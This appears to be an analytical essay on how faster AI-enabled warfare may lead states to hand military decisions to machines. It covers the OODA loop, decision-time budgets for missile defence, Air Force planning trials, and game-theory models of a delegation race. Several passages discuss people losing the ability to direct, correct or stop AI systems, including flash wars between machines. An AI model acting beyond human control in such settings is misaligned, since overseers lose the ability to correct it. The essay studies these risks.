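# How Shrinking Decision Time Leads States to Hand Military Decisions to AI

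## The claim that war is becoming too fast for human decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones and shoot down missiles. In much of this work, the software is already faster than the people supervising it. A growing number of military writers argue that this difference in speed will push states into delegation, which means giving machines the authority to make, or in effect settle, decisions that people used to make. They reason that a state might prefer to keep its officers in charge, but it expects that a rival would act first if it handed the same decisions to machines, and acting second in a war may be too late.

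James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, makes one of the strongest versions of the claim in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He writes that in conflicts after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any military that insists on keeping people "in the loop", or even "on the loop", will lose.

A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act without that person's approval. Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes individuals as targets in Gaza, works this way, though Lacey repeats reports that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide whether to engage. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself and the person can only stop it, as when a ship's missile defences fire automatically while the crew watches. People are out of the loop when they have no part in what the machine does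 after switching it on. Lacey imagines drone swarms of this sort, which carry their own command software in case communications fail. These labels describe a person's formal authority, not how much thought the person has time to give a decision.

Some of Lacey's evidence comes from systems already in use. He says that the Pentagon's Maven targeting software made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude made it ten times faster again, which allowed American forces to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. But his prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do and improves itself without their help. He expects AGI by 2035, even after doubling the most pessimistic forecast he cites.

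Lacey then describes a war in which software agents command millions of cheap drones that attack in waves. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 on the first, one agent reassigns some of the rest. If the whole swarm is lost, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere, and agents higher still may abandon the Taiwan Strait for a better opportunity. People write the "commander's intent", a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages, before the fighting starts. Once it begins, Lacey thinks, a side that slows down to let a person intervene will have its forces shattered.

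He is less sure of the premise than this suggests. He says that his propositions require AGI, but a few paragraphs later he says that planners should expect much the same war if AGI never arrives, because systems trained narrowly for fighting would be enough. He also accepts that AGI may be brittle when it meets something outside its training data, and that the loser of the machine battle may refuse to give up, in which case soldiers on the ground would settle the war. These concessions limit his claim to opening battles between two forces that both run on such systems, and nobody has fought a battle of that kind.

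Lacey does reserve one decision for people, whether to start the war, because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war. But he also wants the systems ready to defend themselves without authorization once an enemy attacks, since the first battles could be over before a president decides anything. A machine would then have to judge whether an attack has begun, and a false alert could lead it to start a war without a human decision.

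### Where the idea comes from

The "loop" in most of this writing is the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described in briefings now collected as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Each side tries to complete the cycle before the other, so that the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd wrote on one of his charts, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives" (reproduced on Slightly East of New, 2017, a website about his work).

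Boyd drew the idea from three kinds of examples: American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s over Korea, Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976, and the German defeat of France in 1940. Only the dogfights depended on seconds. At Entebbe and in France, the losers had hours or weeks, and they lost in large part because they misread the situation. Being "faster" in Boyd's sense therefore includes understanding sooner, which is the orienting step, so a machine that reacts in a microsecond gains little if its picture of the situation is wrong.

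Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argued that AI cannot reliably help people read the strategic environment, let alone replace them, so growing dependence on it makes human involvement in strategic decisions more important. This objection applies most strongly to AI as it stood in 2022. Lacey would answer that AGI orients better than any staff officer, but Boyd's cases can't show whether future systems will do so.

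Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary under Barack Obama and briefly under Donald Trump, brought the speed argument into American policy, at first with a firm limit. The Daily Herald quoted him as saying at a 2016 event, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He made an exception for things "that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. In remarks that the NZ Herald also carried, he added that other countries might not accept this limit. He said authoritarian regimes might like autonomous weapons because they keep the power to act among a handful of leaders.

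Work's programme at the time, the "Third Offset", aimed to restore America's military lead over its main competitors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told an audience in 2016 that it would accelerate human control of forces, not replace it. In an interview with Joint Force Quarterly (2017), he described machines exchanging data so that a human operator could make more timely decisions. But Work defined the exception to human control by speed, so it grows as more of war speeds up. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that by May 2017 he was telling a conference he had started to believe AI would change the nature of war, not only the way people wage it.

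About two months later, the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain gave the idea its best-known name in their article "On Hyperwar". Their later book, *Hyperwar*, explains that in the Second World War the word referred to a global war with many theatres at once. They redefined it as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that the response becomes nearly instantaneous.

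They argue partly that a person can make only so many decisions before needing rest, while anyone can copy software onto cheap hardware, which gives a commander a practically unlimited supply of decision-making. Their argument is also about coordination. A small force that can mass at one point, strike and scatter before the enemy reinforces can beat a larger one, and machines could do this repeatedly. People would provide "broad, high-level inputs" and the machines would plan and adapt.

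In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, Husain spoke of shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness", but he also said that the choice to begin hostilities rests with people and that firing may still need a person in the loop in low-intensity conflict. He saw a need to balance the risk of losing safety and transparency by reducing human control too much too soon against the risk of keeping so much control that an enemy could act faster. Allen and Husain (2021) took a similar position in their talk *AI Will Change War*, predicting that human control over most decisions would be minimized and calling for safer and more explainable systems. According to NSI's summary, Allen also urged American leaders to make moving quickly through the loop critical to their strategy.

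Both men were among the most vocal early proponents of the claim, and both had ties to SparkCognition, a company that sold AI. Husain ran the company, and its press published the book. By 2021, Work was on the advisory board of SparkCognition Government Systems, according to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021). These ties don't make the men wrong, but readers should know about them.

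### The Chinese version

Lacey's term for the moment when combat outruns human thought, "battlefield singularity", comes from Chinese military writing. The standard English account, the analyst Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), traces it to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen expected AI to speed up operations until the human mind could no longer keep pace. But his conclusion was milder than Lacey's. He thought commanders would give up their part in each combat decision while keeping ultimate authority, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

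The Chinese and American texts agree partly because each military has been reading the other's forecasts. Kania shows that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had closely studied the Third Offset and adopted Boyd's loop and the in-the-loop and on-the-loop vocabulary. American authors have since borrowed the term "singularity" back from Chinese writers. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, uses it for battle tactics that people can no longer follow.

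Chinese authors also disagree among themselves. Kania found no consensus in the PLA about taking people out of the loop. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida, 2020), a Japanese study of PLA writing, reported an expectation that commanders and machines would normally make decisions together, with unmanned systems at the front and people behind it deciding strategy and directing campaigns. In January 2025 the PLA's newspaper printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay by Rong and Hu (2025), two scholars at China's National Defense University. They argue that a state's weapons deter much less if it withholds from AGI the authority to fire, but that granting this authority lets machines decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu insist that AI stay under human control, and they warn that AGI's advantage in attack would make striking first the best defence.

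That warning concerns strategic stability, a situation in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI threatens it. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, argue that AI speeds up the Boyd cycle in conventional fighting but leaves stability between nuclear powers intact. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and a new arms race more likely. They call for global rules, but also for China to greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces, which would mean joining that race.

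### The argument in five steps

Put together, these texts contain one argument:

1. Rivals will field machines that act faster than people can.
2. The slower side loses.
3. People are the slowest part of the system.
4. States will therefore delegate decisions to machines.
5. People will then have given control away; no machine will have taken it.

The steps are separable, and each can fail while the others hold.

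The first is a forecast about other governments, and the evidence from China is mixed. Kania thought the PLA might be readier than the Americans to take people out of the loop. But she also described senior PLA commanders who dislike delegating even to their own subordinates and sometimes bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves. Such leaders may not want to hand authority to software, particularly if the ruling party sees that as a risk to its own power. Work's guess about authoritarian regimes assumed that they would see a machine as more obedient than a human subordinate, but they could as easily distrust the machine too.

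The war on Iran casts doubt on the second step, that the slower side loses the war. American forces had a much faster targeting system, yet Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed there once again, even with help from AI. Lacey can reply that Iran fought no machine battle of its own and that he already expects some losers to fight on. But that reply weakens the claim to "the slower side loses the first exchange", and a government might accept some risk of that to keep its officers in charge.

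The third step, the claim that war is becoming too fast for human decision, is true of reaction times. The dispute is over what people use the extra time for. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They accept that people are slow, but see this as a reason against handing decisions to AI, because the slow part is the checking. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that good commanders learn through practice to size up a whole situation at a glance, and that AI-assisted command erodes this ability. If so, the third step is partly self-fulfilling, because officers who leave the judging to machines will get slower at it.

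Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth doesn't necessarily follow. A state can delegate missile defence but leave the choice of human targets to people, which was roughly Work's position in 2016. It can also seek an agreement with its rivals or accept the risk. Official opinion currently leans towards delegation, though, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. Delegation may also happen without anyone explicitly choosing it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) places military AI on a spectrum of increasing autonomy that starts with analytic tools, which gather data and detect patterns. Such tools have no authority to make decisions, but they can already influence what the person in charge decides.

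The last step separates this argument from the more familiar fear of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. Misalignment is one cause of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop what AI systems do. But Lacey describes a war in which people lose control even though he assumes that the systems stay aligned and carry out the commander's intent to the letter. No person can track the fighting, "never mind control it". Two aligned systems could even produce a flash war, in which fighting escalates through their interaction before anyone can step in.

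Whether a government has "given away" its authority depends on what people can still do afterwards. Rong and Hu doubt that people could do much, and cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. A government may delegate decisions on the understanding that it can take them back. If the machines turn out to be misaligned, or the rival never slows down, it may be unable to do so, and it may find this out only when it tries.

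## What sets the time available for a military decision

Whether people are too slow for a military decision depends on how much time that decision allows. The time works like a budget:

decision time = warning time − (time to sense + time to transmit + time to act)

Warning time runs from the moment a sensor could first detect an event to the last moment a response would still be useful. Sensors take some of that time to confirm the detection, networks take some to pass on the data, and a weapon takes some to reach its target. A person has whatever time is left to make the decision. If none is left, the state has to either let a machine decide or go without the response.

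The time available for a military decision may be short because of physics, as when a missile is already in the air, because a staff has more targets than it has time to examine, or because a commander wants to move faster than the enemy. Only the physical limit forces delegation regardless of what anyone prefers. A commander with too many targets can add officers or strike less often, and one who has chosen a fast tempo can slow down, though perhaps at some disadvantage.

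### Defending a ship

An anti-ship missile flying 5 metres above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, a radar can see it at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

where the 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 20 metres up, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31.

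The crew doesn't have all of this time to decide. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the ship needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and work out where to aim, that its interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and that the captain wants to hit the missile 10 km from the ship to leave time for a second shot.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
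| From first sight until it is 10 km away | 59 s | 20 s |
| Less time to track and aim | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less interceptor's flight to 10 km | 11 s | 11 s |
| Left for a person | 38 s | none |

An officer has 38 seconds to decide against the slower missile, which is short but workable for a trained crew facing one missile. Against the faster one, the interceptor would have to leave before the ship had worked out where to aim. The captain could let the faster missile come as close as 5 km, which gives the officer about ten seconds, but if the interceptor misses, the ship has less than six seconds left. An attacker who fires eight missiles at once makes all of this worse.

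Navies automated some firing decisions long before modern AI. The US Navy tested the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past a ship's other defences, at sea in 1977, and production began the next year. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages its targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Military Machine, a website about military hardware, puts an engagement at roughly 6 to 8 seconds, or 3 to 4 against a supersonic missile. Even if engagements last twice that long, an officer who had to approve each burst would use up much of that time.

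Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that protects American warships, has a similar setting. Klare (2018), reviewing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, explains that in "auto-special" mode Aegis launches missiles by itself at whatever it has identified as hostile, unless an operator aborts the strike. The operator is on the loop, but the more important human decision comes earlier, when someone switches the mode on. This is pre-delegation, or authority given in advance to act without a further order if stated conditions are met. A captain can spend minutes or hours on that decision and check what else is flying nearby.

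The 92 seconds also depend on how high the navy mounts its radar. Raising it from 20 to 40 metres adds about 26 seconds against the slower missile. A radar on an aircraft at 5,000 metres could detect the same missile 300 km away, almost 17 minutes before impact. Physics therefore forces a state to delegate only if it keeps its current equipment, and a state that wants its officers to keep deciding can sometimes pay for radar that detects missiles from further away.

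### Intercepting a missile as it climbs

Boost-phase interception means hitting a long-range missile while its engines are still burning. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korea's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), says that this phase lasts three to five minutes. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, sensors need until about 45 seconds after launch to detect the missile and estimate its direction well enough to aim an interceptor. The interceptor must hit by 145 seconds to protect Boston, which leaves 100 seconds for its flight. For the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for longer, the times are 65 and 260 seconds, which leaves 195.

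The interceptor needs all of those seconds. The physicists conclude that even firing at the earliest useful moment leaves "no decision time" to check whether the launch is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a trick. Allowing 30 seconds for this check would cut the reach of a fast interceptor against the Hwasong-18 by about 135 km. If North Korea launched from the part of the country that the physicists assume, no safe position at sea or in the air would then be close enough to the missile's path.

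Putting interceptors in orbit avoids the problem of where to base them, but each second given to a person to decide requires more satellites. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calculates the distance an interceptor can cover as its speed multiplied by the time left after its release, so the area it can protect grows roughly with the square of that time. The American Physical Society's numbers fit this rule. A defence needs at least 400 orbiting interceptors against one Hwasong-15, and at least 1,600 against one Hwasong-18, which leaves interceptors about half as much time to fly. By the same rule, giving a person 30 of the 100 seconds available against the Hwasong-18 would roughly double the 1,600.

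The United States may soon have to make this choice for Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans a first stage by 2028, built from existing capabilities, and a second by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that the command-and-control system had passed several tests. But the Pentagon has released few details, so outsiders can't tell how much time the system gives a person to decide.

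Interceptors in orbit would be extremely expensive even if the system allowed no time for a person to decide. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that 7,800 satellites able to engage ten ICBMs would cost about $720 billion over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. MeriTalk reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, has told lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable.

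Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks Golden Dome's timelines require fully autonomous battle management (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). She is probably right about the boost phase, if Golden Dome has a boost-phase layer at all. Her case is weaker for the next phase, when a warhead from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Decoys make interception difficult in this phase, but a person has time to check whether the attack is real. A government that can't accept automatic firing could give up boost-phase interception and keep the later layers.

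Firing missile interceptors by mistake could be very serious. Interceptors aimed at North Korean missiles would often have to fly over China, and Stein and colleagues warn that a system that fires them within 15 seconds of a launch might attack peaceful space rockets.

### Too many targets, or a wish to go faster

People choosing targets for an air campaign run short of time because they have so many cases to review, often when no weapon is flying towards them. Ten officers working eight hours have 80 hours in total. They can give each target 48 minutes if software proposes 100, but less than five minutes if it proposes 1,000. Software that finds targets faster therefore leaves less time for each one, unless the staff grows or the commander accepts that some targets will wait.

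A large number of targets can put a physical limit on decision time when some of them are attacking. Klare describes the Pentagon's expectation that a war with China or Russia would involve so many planes, missiles, tanks and ships at once that operators might lose track of them. Operators couldn't wait until the next day to deal with the ones attacking them, whereas a bridge or a fuel depot will usually still be there.

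In other cases the hurry is a choice. The Space Review reports that the Maven software has cut the time from spotting a target to firing at it from hours to minutes. Those hours decide whether a strike succeeds when the target is a mobile launcher about to drive away. They matter much less for a depot, where the main reason to hurry is to stay ahead of the enemy. The US Air Force openly seeks this advantage. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official article about a trial of AI planning tools, Henley (2026) writes that the driving force behind the trial is the need to "make decisions faster than any adversary".

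One side's choices can also physically limit how much time the other side has to decide. The attacker chooses when to launch the missile and how fast it flies, which leaves the defending ship 31 seconds to respond.

### What planning software saves

The Air Force has run a series of trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to measure how much time AI saves. Software teams built planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the tools with human crews in simulated battles. It reported that in the first trial of 2025, the tools planned about seven times faster than the crews and made no more mistakes.

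The difference was much larger in the second trial. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans for an air strike in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

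The Air Force's own article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. Henley wrote that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts could be right, because people may not have been very accurate either. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third trial, human crews took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 percent.

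Breaking Defense called this a stark contrast with the earlier errors, but the 97 percent figure describes the best tools, not the average. An Air Force lieutenant who took part called some of the output "about 80% solutions". The simulation also couldn't fully include the weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The third trial may therefore not have thoroughly tested how the software handles weather, which was Claude's example of what it had got wrong in the second.

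Cutting the time to write plans from 19 minutes to less than one is still a large gain, but somebody has to check the plans. If an officer needs two minutes per plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, about as long as the human crews took to write theirs. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No officer can read that many under pressure, so the software would have to rank them. If the officer looks only at the top three, the ranking in effect determines much of the decision.

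### Whether AI can lengthen decision time

These results also support the argument that AI's speed can give people more time to decide rather than exclude them from the decision. AI can increase warning time by detecting an attack sooner, and reduce sensing time by sorting data faster. A crew that has 19 minutes and gets a plan in one has 18 left to think about it. Better sensors could also expose a false alarm before anyone has to act on it. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning might add time even in boost-phase defence, but says that nobody has quantified the improvement.

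Planning tools can save time, but staff may use it for more taskings rather than for checking each one. In May 2026, the Air Force tested several planning tools together. Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking had previously taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the tool let them do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The team used the saved time to do more taskings, at about ten minutes each, instead of checking the first. This is one captain's account of an exercise designed to show what the tools could do, so it doesn't prove that commanders would do the same in a war. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a researcher at another trial who found that well-designed tools can free an operator's attention, but the article gives no figures.

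Golden Dome's designers have a financial reason to use any time they gain for the interceptor's flight rather than for human decisions. The CBO, quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, lists how quickly interceptors can launch among the main things that determine how many satellites a defence needs. Suppose better sensors and software cut the release time against a Hwasong-18 from 45 seconds to 15. The Pentagon could give an officer those 30 seconds to decide, or it could let the interceptor fly for 130 seconds instead of 100 and buy about 40 percent fewer satellites. Stein and colleagues think the CBO's estimate already assumes a release time of around 15 seconds, which they believe leaves functionally no decision time.

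Earlier warning can even leave leaders with less time to think, according to *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In its example, China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but couldn't be sure whether China was sending a political signal or preparing for war. A government needs less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret what it sees, so a faster warning may lead it to move forces sooner. The other side then reacts to those forces. The commentary has no example of AI causing this, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that before acting on a warning, leaders ask whether their response will be visible to others and whether it can be reversed.

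*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a reason for more optimism. Leaders and militaries may decline to automate early warning even if they could, because leaders dislike limiting their own options and militaries want systems that work. This seems most likely where acting early gains little, as with a nuclear force that would survive an attack. By contrast, a ship's captain who gains 26 seconds from a taller mast can use them to fire a second shot.

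### Reasons for autonomy other than speed

Militaries also want autonomy for reasons that have little to do with decision time. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and manufacturers have responded with software that can guide a drone to its target after the link fails. Slowing the war down wouldn't remove this reason for autonomy, because jamming would still block the pilots' commands. Jamming doesn't strictly force either side to delegate, though, because both also fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control as far as the cable reaches.

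The Israeli Harpy drone, which Klare also describes, hovers over an area, searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself. No operator has to watch for each radar, which is useful even when there is no time pressure.

Saving on staff is another motive for automation. Major General Francisco Lozano, who manages the US Army's missile programmes, wants AI in fire control to "help us reduce the manpower footprint", according to GovConWire (2025). Defense One (2025) quoted another proponent who would move people from in the loop to on the loop and cut the number needed from a dozen to two. Because two people can check less than twelve in the same time, an army that automates to save staff may create a shortage of time that later becomes a reason to automate more.

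Scharre said in 2018 that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might build them. He warned that this assumption could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

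## Why one side's speed presses the other to delegate

Whether Scharre's prophecy is self-fulfilling depends on what a state gains by delegating, what it loses if only its rival delegates, and how likely it thinks the rival is to delegate. The model below is only an illustration, which separates these three factors for two identical states. Its numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has measured such gains and losses for a real pair of rivals.

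Two states each choose whether to keep human approval for military decisions or delegate them to machines. If both keep approval, each scores 0. If only one delegates, it gains *a* from its speed advantage but loses *d* from accidents its machines cause, so it scores *a* − *d*, while its slower rival loses *b*. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each loses *e*, which covers accidents and the danger of two fast systems interacting.

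With *a* = 4, *d* = 1, *b* = 6 and *e* = 3, a state's scores are:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | −6 |
| Delegate | 3 | −3 |

If the rival keeps human approval, a state that delegates earns 3 instead of 0. If the rival delegates, a state that also delegates loses 3 instead of 6. So each state delegates no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end at −3 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better intelligence about the rival wouldn't help, because a state would still delegate even if it were certain its rival wouldn't.

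### Costlier accidents, and less harm from being slower

If the machines are less reliable, so that accidents subtract 5 points instead of 1, delegating alone scores 4 − 5, or −1. That is worse than the 0 a state scores when neither side delegates, so a state that trusts its rival to keep officers in charge will do the same. But if the rival delegates, joining it still loses 3 points, while holding back loses 6. Each state does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

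If *p* is the chance that the rival delegates, delegating is better when

(1 − *p*)(*a* − *d*) − *pe* > −*pb*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*d* − *a*) / ((*d* − *a*) + (*b* − *e*))

With these numbers the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent. Neither state wants the machines for their own sake, but a 25 percent suspicion is enough to make either one use them. The threshold falls as the harm from being slower rises. If *b* were 12, it would be 10 percent.

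If *b* falls to 2 instead, and the loss from accidents stays at 5, the slower side loses less than it would by delegating too. Keeping human approval is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so suspicion of the rival no longer affects the decision.

Delegation becomes less attractive if accidents do more damage or if being slower does less harm. With these numbers, neither change alone is enough to reliably keep both states from delegating. If only accidents become more damaging, each state may still delegate because it suspects the other will. If only the harm from being slower falls, with *b* cut to 2, each state wants to delegate if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival delegates. One then probably delegates while the other accepts being slower.

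The second lever is more appealing. A navy that puts its radar on aircraft, or an army that spreads out its forces so they survive the first blow, loses less by deciding slowly. The first lever is awkward because nobody sets out to build weapons that have more accidents. Engineers who make military AI more reliable lower *d*, which may move two states from a situation in which both could hold back from delegating into one in which neither will. More reliable machines would presumably also reduce the danger when both states delegate, so this isn't an argument for bad engineering.

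The 25 percent case also assumes that greater harm from accidents raises *d* from 1 to 5 but leaves *e* at 3. If the harm also rises by 4 when both sides delegate, *e* becomes 7, and holding back is better even against a rival that has delegated. The case therefore fits accidents that do most of their harm by breaking a peace that would have held, such as a machine firing on a patrol boat during a quiet week. A mistaken shot may matter less when both sides run fast systems and are already fighting.

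### When fear is enough

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

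Schelling found that such fears don't feed on each other until someone fires, provided both players can see the basic risks. He gave each player some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and scored peace at 1, a successful surprise at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, both players take it into account and neither chooses to attack. Once it passes 50 percent on either side, both attack at once, with no gradual climb between the two outcomes.

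His rule for when to attack compares the odds that the other side will attack with the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In the two-state model, a state loses 1 by wrongly delegating and 3 by wrongly holding back. Odds of one to three equal a 25 percent chance, so his rule and the model's are the same.

One dangerous player is enough to make both attack. When Schelling set the chance of an unprovoked attack at 80 percent for one player and 20 percent for the other, the steadier player attacked in self-defence, and the other, expecting this, attacked too. Delegation works the same way if only one state has reliable machines. That state, with *d* at 1, delegates whatever its rival does. The rival, with *d* at 5, would otherwise keep human approval, but it expects the first state to delegate and so delegates too.

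Fear does compound in another version of his model, where each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A government either attacks or doesn't, but it can tell its officers to act on less evidence. They are then less likely to miss a real attack and more likely to mistake a flock of seagulls for one. This puts the rival in greater danger of being attacked by mistake, so it makes its own system more sensitive, which gives the first government a reason to go further. Both can end up with more sensitive systems than they would have chosen together. An agreement to prevent this is hard to enforce because outsiders can't inspect how long someone will wait to be sure before acting.

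States probably delegate by degrees. A state can add a few conditions under which a machine may fire without human approval, or give the supervising officer ten seconds to object instead of thirty. Each change is small enough to pass as a technical adjustment, and a rival that suspects it can respond with a small change of its own. A model that allows only full human approval or full autonomy leaves out these small steps, so it may make holding back look more stable than it is.

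Schelling also noticed that a player may benefit from being visibly bad at surprise attack, because the other side then has less reason to attack first. He compared the two sides to wary business partners who each put a padlock on the vault, where if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Even a mistaken fear can have these effects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if no such strike were possible. They also note that American politicians describe a race to build superintelligent AI as already under way, although China does not yet appear set on one. A government could similarly misjudge a rival's willingness to give AI command, which is a different decision from building it. In the model, that mistake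 only has to raise the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will delegate above 25 percent.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy in cyber conflict

Speed should force delegation first in computer networks, where attacks move at the speed of the network and there are no ships or soldiers to wait for. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how AI might change each of dozens of published claims about cyber conflict. He based his conclusions on judgement rather than measurement and calls them preliminary.

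He found that AI is unlikely to speed up scanning a network or downloading malware much, because these steps are already quick and a large neural network is slower than ordinary software. AI should help more with slow tactical tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or writing a patch.

Operations take much longer than the tactical steps inside them because people and bureaucracies have to weigh the consequences. Even wiping one infected computer may need someone's permission. Delegating more would remove some of this delay, but Lohn doubts that even superhuman machines would remove all of it. The people with a stake in a decision may want different things that they have never written down, and a person or machine would still have to find out what those people want.

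Operational and strategic pace therefore depends largely on how willing an organisation is to delegate. Lohn suggests that fear of a rival's AI may speed up the use of AI in these decisions more than any advance in its abilities. In the model, this is a rise in *p* with the other numbers unchanged. It is also the most worrying way to delegate, since the machines may not have become any better at the job. Lohn warns that organisations may hand command to AI for speed or scale when it isn't more effective, and get less reliable decisions and more miscalculation.

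According to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, keeping a person in the loop wasn't really a choice a few years ago, because AI couldn't carry out a cyber operation from start to finish. Now that it can, a practical barrier to delegating operations is gone, and keeping people involved has become a real decision. But a government still has to decide what an operation is for and judge whether the target's government will treat it as an act of war.

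### A race that researchers could time

Nobody has good data on how fast rival militaries make decisions, but stock exchanges record their trades to the millisecond. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract and a fund that track the same index of large American companies. When the price of one jumps, the price of the other follows after a short delay. A trader who acts during the delay can sell the more expensive one and buy the cheaper one for an almost certain profit.

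The delays shrank very quickly. A summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, gives the medians:

| Year | How long the price gap lasted | What it earned |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 97 milliseconds | the reference level |
| 2011 | 7 milliseconds | about the same |

The gaps closed about fourteen times faster, but exploiting them stayed just as profitable. Competition had only raised the speed a firm needed to profit from them. The firms were in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that stopped investing in speed would have lost its share to the others, and a firm that kept investing had to invest again when the others caught up.

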